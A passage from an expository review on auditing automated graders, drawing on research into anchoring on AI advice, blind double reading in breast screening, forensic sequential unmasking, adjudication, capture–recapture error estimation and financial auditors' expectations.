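Fogliato and colleagues also used the 60% threshold to isolate the effect of the flag. A finding with 59% confidence should look much like one with 61%, but only the second has a flag. At the threshold, the probability that a radiologist reported the finding jumped by 0.24 in the group that saw the AI's output first and by 0.11 in the group that judged first.

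The second jump is surprisingly large for people who changed so little. Only 47 of their 70 revisions added a finding that the AI had flagged, which raised their reporting of flagged findings by about 4 points. Some of the jump therefore probably reflects real differences between findings on either side of the threshold. If so, the 0.24 overstates the flag's effect, and the 0.13 difference between the groups is a better guide to the added effect of seeing the flag early.

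This extra pull made little difference to accuracy. The radiologists who saw the AI's output first were right on 91% of findings and those who judged first on 90%, compared with 94% for the AI alone. On the findings that experts seldom dispute, judging first lowered accuracy from 96% to 94% when the AI was right and raised it from 62% to 66% when the AI was wrong. By the break-even formula, showing the output first would produce better labels if the AI was right more than 67% of the time (4 / 6), and this AI was right far more often. But all these differences are small enough to be due to chance.

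Judging first did not measurably slow the radiologists down. The two groups averaged 189 and 191 seconds per X-ray, but there were so few radiologists that a real difference of a minute could have gone undetected. The group that judged first seemed to find the AI less useful. They said it had helped on 17% of X-rays, compared with 36% in the other group. They were also less likely to want a colleague's opinion when they reported a finding that the AI had not flagged (6% of such findings, compared with 11%). They may have been justifiably confident, or committing to a judgment first may have made them stubborn.

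Buçinca and colleagues found a clearer benefit when the advice was wrong. They showed online workers photographs of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient with the most carbohydrate. A simulated AI correctly identified that ingredient 75% of the time. Some workers saw its suggestion and explanation immediately. Others used one of three forcing designs, in which they answered first and could then revise, waited 30 seconds for the suggestion, or saw it only if they clicked a button. The analysis covers 199 people.

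When the AI was wrong, unaided workers picked the right ingredient 49% of the time, compared with 8% for workers who saw the suggestion immediately and 27% for those who used the forcing designs. The forcing designs recovered a little less than half of the lost accuracy. Workers followed 64% of wrong suggestions when they saw them immediately and 48% with the forcing designs.

Across all questions, however, the forcing designs made no significant difference (57% correct with forcing, 56% without). Since a quarter of the suggestions were wrong, these averages imply that when the AI was correct, workers got about 67% right with forcing and about 72% without it. The forcing designs seem to have made people more resistant to good suggestions as well as bad ones.

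The published figures combine the three designs, which did not differ significantly from one another. The experiment therefore can't show that committing to an answer does more than a 30-second wait. An organiser who cares only about final labels might get a similar benefit from a delay, but a delay alone doesn't produce an independent first answer for measuring the grader.

The strongest evidence that judging first improves the final answer comes from Green and Chen, in *The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making*. They asked online workers to estimate the probability that a defendant would miss trial or be rearrested before it, or that a borrower would default. The experiment included 1,156 people in the first setting and 732 in the second, and each person judged 40 real cases whose outcomes were known to the researchers. The score for each case was

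1 − (predicted probability − outcome)²,

where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A perfect forecast scores 1, and answering 50% every time scores 0.75.

| Forecast | Defendants | Borrowers |
|---|---|---|
| Unaided | 0.750 | 0.757 |
| Algorithm's forecast visible from the start | 0.774 | 0.802 |
| Judged first: first answer | 0.772 | 0.799 |
| Judged first: revised answer | 0.782 | 0.813 |
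| Algorithm alone | 0.803 | 0.823 |

In both settings, the revised answers scored significantly higher than those of people who saw the forecast from the start. The improvement was small, and the algorithm alone still did better. The response scale may explain part of the contrast with Agudo's results, because someone forecasting a probability can move a little towards the algorithm, while an auditor with only two options must either keep the first answer or reverse it.

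Judging first also seemed to make the algorithm's influence more even between black and white defendants. Green and Chen measured that influence with the same ratio as λ. When the algorithm's forecast was higher than the human one, people who saw it from the start gave it a weight of 0.50 for black defendants and 0.12 for white defendants, a gap of 0.38. Among people who judged first, the gap was 0.07. The comparison is loose because the starting point was each person's own first answer for people who judged first, but other people's average unaided answer for those who saw the forecast from the start. Still, a λ that varies with the kind of item could distort an audit that compares, say, a grader's error rates on two models' answers.

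Other results are less encouraging. *Towards the New XAI* (Le, Miller and colleagues, 2024) cites an earlier experiment by Fogliato and others that found no significant difference in accuracy between the two orders. *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues, 2025) compared explanations shown after an initial decision with similar ones shown before any decision, in an exercise-recommendation task with 628 people. Accuracy and learning were about the same, but people who had to decide first felt less competent and less in control. Together, the experiments suggest that judging first has at most a small effect on the quality of final labels.

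### How independent the locked answer is

In Green and Chen's experiment, the first answers of people who judged before seeing the algorithm's forecast scored clearly higher than those of the unaided group, even though neither group had seen a forecast for that case. Green and Chen think the forecasts people saw on earlier cases had trained them. In the defendant setting, first answers improved over the 40 cases, and in the loan setting they improved sharply after the first case.

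This training was helpful there, but in an audit it could lead an auditor who sees the verdict after every item to gradually adopt the grader's standards. If the grader always passes code that ignores invalid input, the auditor may stop faulting such code. The locked answers would then contain the grader's mistake, and nothing unusual would appear in the record of revisions. The experiment doesn't show whether people pick up an algorithm's errors this way, but the organiser can avoid the risk by revealing no verdicts until the auditor has locked the whole batch. However, the auditor may then have forgotten the details of an item by the time its verdict appears.

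The available evidence gives little sign that auditors rush the first answer because they know they can change it later. Fogliato's radiologists often spent little time on the AI's output after recording their diagnoses, and their total time was about the same as the other group's, so they probably did not rush the first look. Green and Chen paid bonuses for accurate forecasts, and an audit that scores auditors on items with known answers could count their locked first answers to discourage rushing.

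### Which answer to count

The organiser should use the answer the auditor locks in before seeing the verdict to measure the grader. That answer is independent of the verdict, and the organiser can correct it with the auditor's hit and false-alarm rates from an ordinary test on known items, because the auditor sees no verdicts in that test either. The rates may still differ if the grader's false passes are harder to spot than the test items.

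In the batch of 500, the locked answers are the blind auditor's. The auditor faults 50 of the 400 solutions that the grader passed, and the correction formula recovers the true error rate of 10% from that count. Suppose that, after seeing "pass", the auditor withdraws a third of those 50 objections, roughly the share of correct first answers that Agudo's participants lost in the first experiment. The revised answers would then give an error rate of 8.3%, which seems closer to the truth only because the withdrawn false alarms happen to offset some of the missed flaws. Correcting the 8.3% with the rates from the blind test would give 4.4%.

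The revised answer may still be the better final label, but the organiser has to check whether it is. With only two possible labels, every revision either fixes a mistake or creates one, so revising improves the labels only if more than half of the revisions are right. The table shows the batch's disagreements, which are the items an auditor would have reason to reconsider.

| Locked answer and verdict | Items | Auditor right | Grader right |
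|---|---|---|---|
| Auditor says flawed, grader passed | 50 | 32 | 18 |
| Auditor says sound, grader failed | 24 | 5 | 19 |

If the auditor adopted the grader's verdict in every disagreement, the final labels would match the grader's and contain 45 errors. If the auditor did so only when the grader had failed the solution, there would be 31 errors, about as good as the 32 made by the auditor who saw the verdicts from the start, and the locked answers would still be available for measuring the grader. An auditor as reluctant as Fogliato's radiologists would change their answer in only about four of the 74 disagreements, so showing the verdicts would achieve almost nothing.

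This one-way rule works here because the invented grader's fails are much more reliable than the auditor's "sound" labels on the same items. The rule would do harm with a grader that often rejects good work. An organiser can find out which kind of grader they have by checking a sample of revisions against known labels, or by asking someone else to settle the disagreements. Agudo and colleagues similarly recommend that people judge first, the AI offer a second opinion, and an outside auditor or committee decide when the two disagree.

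### Second readers in radiology

When software acts as a second reader in radiology, radiologists already judge the images before seeing its verdict. Fujioka, Tsukada and colleagues (2024) report in *The Future of Breast Cancer Diagnosis in Japan with AI and Ultrasonography* that many approved products work this way. They add that concurrent reading, in which the radiologist sees the software's output while examining the images, is faster and suits emergencies. Software can also act as a first reader, in which case the radiologist assesses only the areas it has selected.

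A second reader's purpose is to catch lesions that the radiologist missed. The revised reading therefore becomes the diagnosis, and the unaided reading mainly ensures that someone has searched the whole image. This resembles the one-way rule in the batch, where a "fail" from the grader prompts the auditor to add a flaw. The unaided reading is more useful when auditing a grader, because the grader's accuracy is in question.

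First-reader use corresponds to an audit in which people check only the items the grader failed. It saves the most time, and Fujioka and colleagues note that it requires very accurate software. Such an audit could not count false passes, because auditors would never see the items the grader passed.

### Sequential unmasking in forensic science

Forensic examiners face a related problem when they compare a trace from a crime scene, such as a smudged fingerprint, with a reference sample from a suspect. An examiner who has just studied the suspect's print may see its features in the smudge and count them as evidence of a match. Dror, Thompson and Meissner (2015), in *Context Management Toolbox*, call this circular reasoning. Their remedy, linear sequential unmasking, requires the examiner to analyse and document the trace before seeing the reference sample.

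An earlier version, called sequential unmasking, let examiners change their first analysis freely, provided they documented the changes. Dror and colleagues consider this too lenient, since documenting a biased change doesn't prevent it. They cite an FBI study in which one mistaken identification involved substantial revisions after the examiner had seen the reference print. But forbidding all changes would also be a mistake, because seeing the reference sample can help an examiner notice a genuine oversight.

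They suggest several compromises. A laboratory could limit the number of changes, or let examiners add features to the first analysis but not delete any. It could also have examiners rate their confidence in each part of the analysis before seeing the reference sample. They could then revise tentative judgements fairly freely, but changing a confident one might require a blind review by another examiner or be forbidden. Many low-confidence judgements would be an early warning, and several examiners could then analyse the trace independently before anyone saw the reference.

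The confidence rule would suit an audit well. An auditor who was unsure whether a solution was flawed could change the label after seeing "pass". If the auditor had been certain, wanting to withdraw the objection would be a reason for someone else to look at the solution. The rule might have helped with Agudo's cases, where many people gave up a correct answer that all the witnesses supported. Dror and colleagues argue for their procedure but don't test it, so it may not improve final decisions. Researchers have since developed an expanded version, and CSAFE's *A Practical Tool for Information Management in Forensic Decisions* (2025) presents a worksheet and training materials for laboratories that want to use it.

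The same order could help auditors who work with a reference answer. Someone who reads the model solution to a proof first may fill gaps in the submitted proof without noticing. The auditor could instead assess the submitted proof alone, then compare it with the model solution, and see the grader's verdict last. This last step is optional, because an auditor can judge a proof without seeing the verdict, whereas a fingerprint examiner must eventually look at the suspect's print to make the comparison.

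## Blind review and the settling of disagreements

An auditor who never sees the grader's verdict can't copy it, but also disagrees with the grader more often, and someone then has to decide who was right. Breast screening offers the best evidence on both points, because many programmes have two radiologists read every mammogram, and some hide the first radiologist's decision from the second.

### Blind double reading

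*Blinded double reading yields a higher programme sensitivity than non-blinded double reading* (Klompenhouwer, Voogd and colleagues, 2015) compared the two arrangements in the south of the Netherlands. From July 2009 to July 2011, the programme alternated monthly between hiding the first radiologist's decision from the second and showing it. Radiologists read 44,491 mammograms in the blind months and 42,996 in the others. If either radiologist wanted further tests, the programme recalled the woman. The researchers then followed the women for two years to find the cancers that screening had missed.

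| | First decision hidden | First decision shown |
|---|---|---|
| Women recalled | 3.3% | 2.8% |
| Women recalled who had no cancer | 2.6% | 2.2% |
| Cancers found per 1,000 women | 7.4 | 6.5 |
| Share of recalled women who had cancer | 22% | 23% |
| Programme sensitivity | 83% | 76% |

Programme sensitivity is the share of all cancers, found at screening or later, that screening found. For every 1,000 women, blind reading would find 0.9 more cancers at screening, leave 0.6 fewer to appear afterwards, and recall 4.4 more women. The difference in sensitivity was statistically significant, but the difference in cancers found per 1,000 women was not (*p* = 0.14). Alternating months compares a programme with itself, which removes many of the differences that complicate comparisons between clinics, although it is not random assignment.

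*Impact of the second reader on screening outcome at blinded double reading* (Coolen, Voogd and colleagues, 2018) reports how many recalls and cancers a blind second reader added across 99,013 later mammograms from the same part of the country. The first reader recalled 2,928 women, of whom 616 had cancer. The second reader recalled another 612, of whom 82 had cancer. The extra recalls produced about 6.5 false alarms for each cancer, compared with 3.8 for the first reader's recalls.

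The second readers were not necessarily less skilled, because the extra recalls all came from women the first reader had cleared, among whom cancer was rarer and probably harder to see. An auditor who objects to a grader's passes is in the same position. Coolen and colleagues add that some of the extra cancers may never have caused harm, since most were small or at an early stage, and that radiologists might read differently without a second reader to catch what they miss.

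At English breast screening centres, a third reader or a group settles disagreements. Radiologists call this arbitration, and in audit terminology it is adjudication. In *Optimising breast cancer screening reading*, Cooper, Jenkinson and colleagues (2021) analysed 1,119,191 women screened at 43 centres. When the second reader was blind, the centres recalled slightly fewer women (3.96%, compared with 4.16% when the reader was not blind), and more of those recalled had cancer (22.1%, compared with 20.6%). Sensitivity was practically the same, at 82.4% and 82.6%.

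Hiding the first reader's decision could reduce recalls by sending more of them to adjudication. When the first reader recalled a woman, second readers disagreed 39% of the time if they were blind to that decision and 33% of the time if they could see it. Recalls that the second reader copied bypassed adjudication. In the Netherlands, where every disagreement led to a recall, blinding found more cancers but also produced more false alarms. In England, where adjudicators could decide against a recall, blinding seems to have removed some false alarms instead.

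The English comparison is less secure, because the centres chose their own arrangements. First readers also recalled fewer women where the second reader was blind, and copying can't explain that. However, the pattern was similar at six centres that used both arrangements.

The English and Dutch results also differ on whether second readers object less often when they can see that the first reader cleared a woman, which matters most for false passes. In England, second readers recalled about 2.3% of the women whom the first reader had cleared at their first screening, whether or not they could see the decision. In the Netherlands, the lower recall rate in the unblinded months suggests that seeing the decision did reduce objections. One possible reason for the difference is that a Dutch objection sent the woman for tests, while an English one only sent her mammogram to someone else. If so,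 a displayed "pass" will influence auditors more when their objections take effect without a further check.

Auditors who can look at the verdict if they wish are not blinded. In *Service and clinical impacts of reader bias in breast cancer screening*, de Vries, Staff and colleagues (2023) studied a Scottish service where second readers start blind but can choose to see the first reader's opinion. Across 81 pairs, readers agreed more when the first reader was the more experienced. The records did not show who had looked, and the study found no link between agreement and the number of cancers detected. But auditors who think the grader is more expert than they are may be the most tempted to check its answer.

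### AI as the first reader

The first readers in all of these comparisons were human. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* (Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues, 2026), either a radiologist or a commercial AI system marked 220 women's mammograms, and four other radiologists reviewed the marks. Half of the time, the reviewers knew whether the marks came from a person or the AI. Otherwise the source was hidden, and the human and AI marks looked the same.

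Knowing the source helped the second readers correct more of the first reader's errors (19.1% instead of 13.6%). They were also more sceptical of the AI. When the first readings were equally right or equally wrong, the odds of a correct final decision were about twice as high after an AI reading as after a human one. The improvement came mainly from rejecting the AI's false alarms, which correspond to false fails. The Dutch sensitivity figures concern missed cancers, which correspond to false passes, so the two results do not necessarily conflict.

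The second readers upheld 303 of the 316 correct cancer findings they received, but found only 20 of the 52 cancers that the first reader, human or AI, had missed. Anchoring may explain some of the other 32 misses, but a cancer that one reader misses is probably hard for the next reader too. Because nobody in this experiment read the mammograms blind, the results can't show how many of the 32 a blind reader would have found.

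The second readers also dismissed 13 cancers that the AI had correctly marked, but none that a radiologist had marked. In six of the 13 cases they did not know that the marks came from the AI, so distrust of machines can't be the whole explanation. The AI also raised more false alarms than the radiologists did, and final accuracy was lower when it read first (80.8% instead of 85.0%).

The Dutch result therefore probably applies to cancers that an AI misses, but not necessarily to its false alarms. The eye-tracking study supports the point about missed cancers, because NHS readers who could see the software's output caught far fewer of the cancers it had missed. No study here alternates blind and unblinded review of an AI's decisions in routine work, as the Dutch programme did with human decisions, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

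### The cost in disagreements

In the batch of 500 solutions, 32 of the blind auditor's 50 objections to the grader's passes are right and 18 are wrong. The organiser can correct the error rate with a formula, but correcting the labels requires adjudication.

Even a perfect adjudicator who saw only those 50 solutions would underestimate the error rate. The adjudicator would confirm 32 false passes, or 8% of the 400, but the true figure is 10%. The other eight are among the 350 solutions that both the grader and the auditor passed, so they never reach the adjudicator. Adding a random sample of these agreed passes would help, but about 98% of them are sound, so a sample of 100 would contain only two or three flawed ones.

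*Beyond Majority Vote* (2026) shows how one-sided a pool of disputed items can become. It selected 834 sections of medical text for adjudication after human annotators and a model grader had checked them for factual errors. The annotators disagreed with one another on 402 sections. In 389, only the grader had found an error, and in eight, all the annotators had found an error that the grader missed. The remaining 35 contained planted errors that neither the annotators nor the grader had found, and would have looked like successful agreement if the errors had not been planted.

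Adjudication can also undo the benefit of blind review. Cooper and colleagues describe a follow-up to the Dutch comparison in which a third radiologist retrospectively settled each disagreement. With adjudication, blind reading would have had a sensitivity of 76%, no better than unblinded reading without adjudication. The third radiologist would have prevented many false alarms but also dismissed real cancers.

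It takes less work to adjudicate only the doubtful objections. Klompenhouwer, Weber and colleagues, in *Arbitration of discrepant BI-RADS 0 recalls by a third reader*, considered disagreements in which the reader who wanted a recall had rated the finding as needing more images, a category with a fairly low risk of cancer. Adjudicating only these would have reduced recalls without reducing sensitivity. In an audit, a confident objection backed by a failing test could stand, while an objection that the auditor marked as unsure would go to someone else.

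The amount of adjudication depends on how often the automated grader flags cases that the human did not. In *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, Warren, Venton and colleagues (2026) replaced the second human reader with Google's AI system in a study of 45,602 women. Adjudications rose from 891 to 2,158 at a centre that adjudicated only disagreements, and by 22% at another that adjudicated every recall. The change still saved an estimated 36% to 44% of the readers' time, even assuming that an adjudication takes five times as long as an ordinary reading.

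### What the adjudicator should know

An adjudicator who knows which opinion came from the grader may trust it too much or too little. In the study by Warren and colleagues, pairs of readers settled the disputed cases after seeing the first human opinion and the AI's marks. Before adjudication, either the first reader or the AI had flagged 32% of the cancers that later surfaced between screenings, compared with 15% for two human readers. After adjudication, the figures fell to 9% and 6%, so most of the AI's extra early detections were lost.

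The adjudicators correctly overruled the AI in 2,307 of the 3,124 cases where it had recalled a woman without cancer, but they also overruled it on 93 cancers that it had correctly recalled. Some of these mistakes were understandable, because for 36 of the 84 overruled cancers with a recorded location, the AI had marked only the wrong place. An auditor might likewise reject a grader's correct "fail" because the grader gave a bad reason for it.

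In *Improving breast cancer screening workflows with machine learning*, Xi and Golden (2026) conclude that researchers should work on trust and on better explanations of the AI's results. Hiding whether an opinion came from the AI or a human might also help, but this study could not test that because the AI's marks appeared on the images and the human opinions were on paper.

A Swedish trial more strongly suggests that adjudicators discount an AI. *Human-AI Interaction in the ScreenTrustCAD Trial*, by Dembrower, Crippa and colleagues, examined which women with flagged mammograms a panel of radiologists recalled. According to AuntMinnie's *Do radiologists trust mammography AI software?*, the panel recalled 14.2% of the women whom only one radiologist had flagged and 4.6% of those whom only the AI had flagged. Yet among the recalled women, 22% of those flagged only by the AI had cancer, compared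 with 3.4% of those flagged only by one radiologist.

The panel seems to have demanded more evidence before accepting the AI's flags. The figures don't quite prove this, because they describe the average recalled woman, and a borderline case could have been much less likely to have cancer. The AI's group might also have contained a few obvious cancers and many obvious false alarms. But a gap this large would be surprising if the panel had applied the same standard to both groups.

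On the other hand, the source of a verdict can be useful evidence. In the batch, the auditor is usually right when objecting to a pass, but the grader is usually right when it fails a solution that the auditor thought sound. An adjudicator who knew this could improve the final labels. But using those labels to measure the grader would be circular, since they would already depend on an assumption about its accuracy.

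Some evaluations of language models go further and count the models' own labels as votes. *Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?* (2026) had two people re-examine disputed labels for hallucinations, meaning unsupported statements by a model. They saw the original label and the reasons given by two of the language models under evaluation. If the two people still disagreed after discussion, the final label came from a vote among five labels: the original, one from each model and one from each person.

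*JEV-as-a-Judge* (2026) leaves the final decision on disputed items to people. A human annotator and a language model each label the item. If the labels match, that label stands, and otherwise a human adjudicator decides. The paper warns that the language model may share weaknesses with the graders under study, so a match isn't independent confirmation of the annotator's label. On one benchmark, the labels matched only 58% of the time, leaving the rest to the adjudicator.

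For measurement, it is probably safest for the adjudicator to judge the item first and then read both sets of reasons in random order, without being told where each came from. The organiser might need to rewrite the reasons in a common format, because a grader's prose is often easy to recognise. Mixing in items on which the verdicts agreed would also stop the adjudicator from assuming that someone must have found a flaw.

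An adjudicator also needs better evidence, since another opinion based on the same material may repeat the same mistake. In *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening*, senior readers reviewed 1,345 additional mammograms that an AI had flagged. They recalled 55 women and found 11 cancers. They dismissed more than half of the flags after looking at each woman's earlier mammograms. An adjudicator reviewing a programming solution might similarly need new tests or time to trace the code by hand.

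### Estimating what both reviewers missed

Independent reviews make it possible to estimate how many errors neither reviewer found. The method, called capture–recapture, comes from ecology. To count the fish in a lake, ecologists catch some, mark them, release them, and later catch a second sample. If half of the second sample is marked, the first catch probably contained about half of the fish in the lake.

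Suppose an auditor and a grader separately look for errors in a set of proofs. The auditor finds 24 and the grader finds 20, with 12 in common. The auditor has found 12 of the grader's 20 errors, or 60%. If the auditor finds 60% of all errors, then 24 is 60% of the total, and the total is 40. In general,

estimated total = (errors found by the auditor × errors found by the grader) / errors found by both.

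Together they have found 24 + 20 − 12 = 32 different errors, so about eight remain. A version called the Chapman estimate, which *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization* (2026) uses to count links in a computer-checked proof, adds 1 to each of the three numbers and subtracts 1 from the result. It gives 39.4 errors in total here and still works when the two lists share no errors.

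If the auditor could see the grader's list, they might confirm 16 of its 20 errors and find only eight others. The auditor's total would still be 24, but the estimate of all errors would fall to 24 × 20 / 16 = 30. Together, the two reviewers would have found 28 different errors, fewer than in a blind review, yet only two would seem to remain when there were actually 12.

Software engineers have used this method for decades to estimate how many defects an inspection missed. *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization* describes early work by Eick and others on 13 reviews of planned software features. Nobody knew the true number of defects in those reviews, so the work could not show whether the estimates were right.

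False alarms, by contrast, raise the estimate. Ecologists who identify animals by their DNA sometimes misread a sample and record an animal that doesn't exist. This "ghost" never appears in a second sample, so it adds to the count but not to the overlap. In the batch of 500, the grader fails 100 solutions and the blind auditor marks 126 as flawed, with 76 in common. The formula gives about 166 flawed solutions, far above the true 135. If an adjudicator first removes the false alarms, the counts fall to 95 and 108, and the formula gives the correct total of 135.

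The method gives the exact answer only because the auditor and the grader in the example miss flaws independently, which is doubtful for real errors. *Estimating Omissions from Searches* (2012), which applies the method to two people searching the literature, warns that it fails when some items are much harder to find than others. Both searchers find the easy items, see a large overlap, and conclude that they have found nearly everything.

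For example, suppose a set of proofs contains 50 obvious errors and 50 subtle ones. Two reviewers work independently, and each finds 90% of the obvious errors and 10% of the subtle ones, for a total of 50. About 41 of these are found by both, so the formula estimates that there are 61 errors in all. Together the reviewers have found 59, so they appear to have missed two when they have actually missed 41. The estimate is far too low, even though neither reviewer influenced the other, because both had trouble finding the subtle errors.

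Smaller dependence between samples also biases the estimate. *Estimation of population size based on capture recapture designs* (2021) simulates three samples, each of which catches roughly half of a population. An individual caught in the first sample has a 60% chance of being caught in the second, instead of 50%. An estimate that treats the first two samples as independent puts the share caught at least once at 95.4%, when the true share is 87.5%. The estimated share missed is therefore 4.6%, little more than a third of the true 12.5%.

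The auditor's and grader's lists alone can't show whether the two reviews were independent, because the method uses all three counts they provide (errors found by the auditor only, by the grader only, and by both) to estimate the total number of errors and each reviewer's detection rate. Planted errors offer a separate check, as *Beyond Majority Vote* shows with the 35 that everyone missed, but they are informative only if they resemble the real ones.

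People and machines have partly different blind spots. In *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, a person working with an AI found more cancers before adjudication than two people did, but missed 40 that the two people had found. These differences make the combined review more complete, but they don't make the remaining errors independent. So when the reviewers share blind spots, the estimate is best treated as a minimum, and only after someone has removed the false alarms.

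The organiser should also record which errors each reviewer found. *Estimating the rate of defects under imperfect sampling inspection* (2017) gives an example with two inspectors and 200 items that contain an average of ten defects each. When the defects found by both inspectors are known, the estimate of that average has a standard deviation of 0.2. When only each inspector's totals are known, the best available method gives an estimate with a standard deviation of 0.9.

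### Independent aggregation

Blind judgements can also produce good final labels if someone combines them afterwards. In Berger and colleagues' hybrid confirmation tree, a person and an AI judge the same case independently. If they agree, their answer stands; otherwise, a second person's judgement decides the case.

They tested this rule on ten existing datasets, covering tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer, detecting deepfakes and judging whether news headlines were true. For each case, they combined the AI's answer with every pair of people who had judged it without help, and calculated how often the rule would have been right. They compared this with the accuracy of people who had received the AI's advice. The rule was more accurate on all ten datasets, by 0.2 to 6.6 percentage points, and by about 4.5 points overall. It needed a second person in 22% to 49% of cases.

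The tree's advantage came from how it settled disagreements. When the AI was right and the person initially disagreed, people who received its advice adopted it only 34% of the time, while an independent second person agreed with the AI 71% of the time. When the AI was wrong and the person had been right, people who received advice kept their own answer 80% of the time, while the second person rejected the AI's answer only 47% of the time. The tree did better overall because the AI was right more often than it was wrong.

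Berger and colleagues explain this with signal detection theory, treating the task as telling correct advice from incorrect advice. After disagreeing with advice, people adopt it 34% of the time when it is correct (*h*) and 20% of the time when it is incorrect (*f*), which gives a *d′* of only about 0.43. Their criterion is also too high, since they demand a lot of evidence before changing their minds.

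Suppose people and the AI are each right 80% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. Writing *p* for a person's accuracy and *a* for the AI's, the accuracy of the tree is

*pa* + *p*²(1 − *a*) + *pa*(1 − *p*).

The terms cover the cases where the first person and the AI are both right, where only the first person is right and the second agrees, and where only the AI is right and the second person agrees with it. The result is 90%. The accuracy of people who receive advice is

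*pa* + *p*(1 − *a*)(1 − *f*) + (1 − *p*)*ah*,

which comes to 82%. To match the tree with a neutral criterion, they would need a *d′* of about 1.7 for telling good advice from bad, roughly four times what they had. The tree never asks people to judge the advice. It only asks them to judge the case, which they are often better at.

The exception is when people can hardly judge the case themselves. In one dataset of real and fake hotel reviews, people spotted the fakes with 51% accuracy and the AI with 87%. By the formula, the tree would be right only about 70% of the time, because the second person is almost guessing. People did better than the tree in three versions of this task where they also saw explanations or examples. If auditors can't follow a proof, adding another auditor who can't follow it either will not help much.

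The second person's skill matters more generally. When the first person performed poorly, the tree beat AI advice by 17 points if the second performed well, but was about one point worse if the second also performed poorly. Since the second person sees only disputed cases, an organiser can save the most expert auditors for that role.

In the batch, a second blind auditor with the same error rates as the first would have to judge 74 disputed solutions. The final labels would contain about 20 errors, compared with 45 for the grader alone and 32 for a single auditor who sees the verdicts. This is a large improvement for 15% more judgements, but it assumes that the auditors and the grader make unrelated mistakes. The 47% figure above suggests that their mistakes are related in practice.

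These labels are excellent, but they would still understate the grader's error rate. The tree accepts the eight flawed solutions that the first auditor and the grader both passed, and the second auditor wrongly sides with the grader on about six more. Only about 27 of the grader's 400 passes would be labelled "flawed", an apparent error rate of 6.6%. The unblinded audit understates the rate by almost the same amount. The organiser should measure the grader with the first blind judgements, as in sequential review.

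The tree's results also come from people who didn't know they were settling a dispute. The real adjudicators in the breast screening studies could see the competing opinions, and they discarded many of the AI's correct opinions. An organiser who wants the tree's benefits should show the second auditor only the item.

### Noisy labels and written criteria

All of this assumes that unaided auditors can judge the items reasonably well. In *How (not) to Incorporate Humans into LLM-evaluation?*, Dietz objects that they often can't. The work is so tedious that people lose interest, and their labels contain consistent biases as well as random noise. Dietz makes an exception for highly paid assessors, such as those for the TREC evaluations.

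Noise in the auditor's judgments quickly adds to the work of blind review. If a vague rubric raised the auditor's false-alarm rate from 5% to 15%, the auditor would fault 86 of the grader's 400 passes, and 54 of those objections would be wrong. Most adjudication would then deal with the auditor's mistakes. Showing the verdict would reduce the number of disagreements, but mostly by hiding the noise.

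Dietz proposes dividing the work differently. Human experts decide which pieces of information, called nuggets, a good answer must contain. For a question about a drug, an expert might list the usual dose, two dangerous interactions and the need for a blood test. A language model then does the repetitive work of checking hundreds of answers for these nuggets. Dietz is also developing ways to help with writing the lists while leaving the initiative to the experts.

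Checking an answer for specific facts, or nuggets, should make blind audits easier, because "Does the answer mention the blood test?" is a much clearer question than "How good is this answer out of 10?" Two auditors are more likely to agree on it, and an adjudicator can settle a dispute by pointing to a sentence. But the model can still match a nugget to the wrong sentence, so the matches also need auditing, and an auditor who sees the model's match can anchor on it just as they would on a displayed score.

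A list of required facts also can't cover everything, since an answer may include them all and add a dangerous falsehood that the expert never thought to exclude. Because people's criteria tend to change as they read, experts could write a first list before seeing any answers, then revise it after a blind reading of a small sample. Auditors would also need a space to report flaws that the list doesn't mention. The proposal therefore makes blind judgement more reliable but doesn't replace it, and auditors can see the criteria and source documents while the verdict stays hidden.

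## How financial auditors form an expectation before reading the client's figure

Financial auditors check figures that the client has already supplied. If a property company reports rental income of $2.19 million, an auditor can estimate the income from other information, such as the number of flats and the usual rent, and compare the two figures. Auditors call this estimate an expectation. If they see the client's figure before making the estimate, they risk anchoring on it, like someone who sees a grader's verdict too early.

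### Expectation, tolerance and difference

The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) sets the rules for audits of US public companies. Its standard *AS 2305* calls this kind of test a substantive analytical procedure. The auditor can build the expectation from earlier accounts, budgets, industry figures or facts outside the accounts. To test total salaries, for example, the auditor might start from the number of employees.

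The expectation must be precise enough to expose an error that matters. When planning the test, the auditor also considers how large a difference between the expectation and the client's figure to accept without investigating further. If the difference exceeds that amount, the auditor can ask the company's managers to explain it, but should ordinarily check their answer against other evidence.

Suppose the property company owns 150 flats. (The figures are invented.) Last year's audited accounts show an average rent of $1,200 a month, and an outside letting agent's records show that tenants occupied 95% of the flats this year. The auditor's expectation is

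150 × 12 × $1,200 × 0.95 = $2,052,000.

The auditor decides to accept a difference of up to $60,000, then looks at the client's figure of $2,190,000. It is $138,000 higher than the auditor expected, so the auditor asks about it. A manager replies that rents went up. The leases confirm that 40 tenants paid $100 a month more than last year, which explains $48,000. The other $90,000 is still over the limit, so the auditor goes through the bank records and finds that the company counted 75 deposits of $1,200 as income. It will have to return those deposits, so they aren't income.

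If the auditor had seen the $2.19 million first, they would have known the figure was high and might have assumed that all rents rose by 5%. That assumption sounds reasonable and gives an expectation of $2,154,600. The difference would then have been only $35,400, so the auditor would have accepted the client's figure and never found the deposits.

The tolerance makes anchoring more harmful here than in an average of scores, where part of the error still shows. In this example, any anchoring weight λ above about 0.57 brings the difference under the $60,000 tolerance, so the auditor doesn't investigate.

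The auditor could also use the client's figure to calculate the expectation, which the PCAOB calls circular auditing. Dividing the reported income of $2,190,000 by the number of occupied months gives an average rent of about $1,281. Multiplying that average by the same number of months always returns the client's figure, even if that figure is wrong.

### An experiment on the order of events

*How Does an Initial Expectation Bias Influence Auditors' Application and Performance* (Pike, Curtis and Chui, 2013) reviews experiments that began with William Kinney and Wilfred Uecker in 1982. Auditors who could see the client's current figure tended to form expectations closer to it. Kinney and Uecker suggested that this could lead auditors to accept a figure that was seriously wrong. But their experiment and two later ones found that auditors with biased expectations requested more information roughly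 as often as the others. The experimenters never supplied that information, so they couldn't tell whether it would have corrected the bias.

Pike and colleagues had 59 senior auditors from one of the four largest accounting firms work through a case based on a real audit and reach a conclusion. The client had reported a gross profit (sales minus the cost of the goods sold) of $20.0 million. This was $1 million too high because its managers had valued goods at planned costs and had not adjusted them to actual costs.

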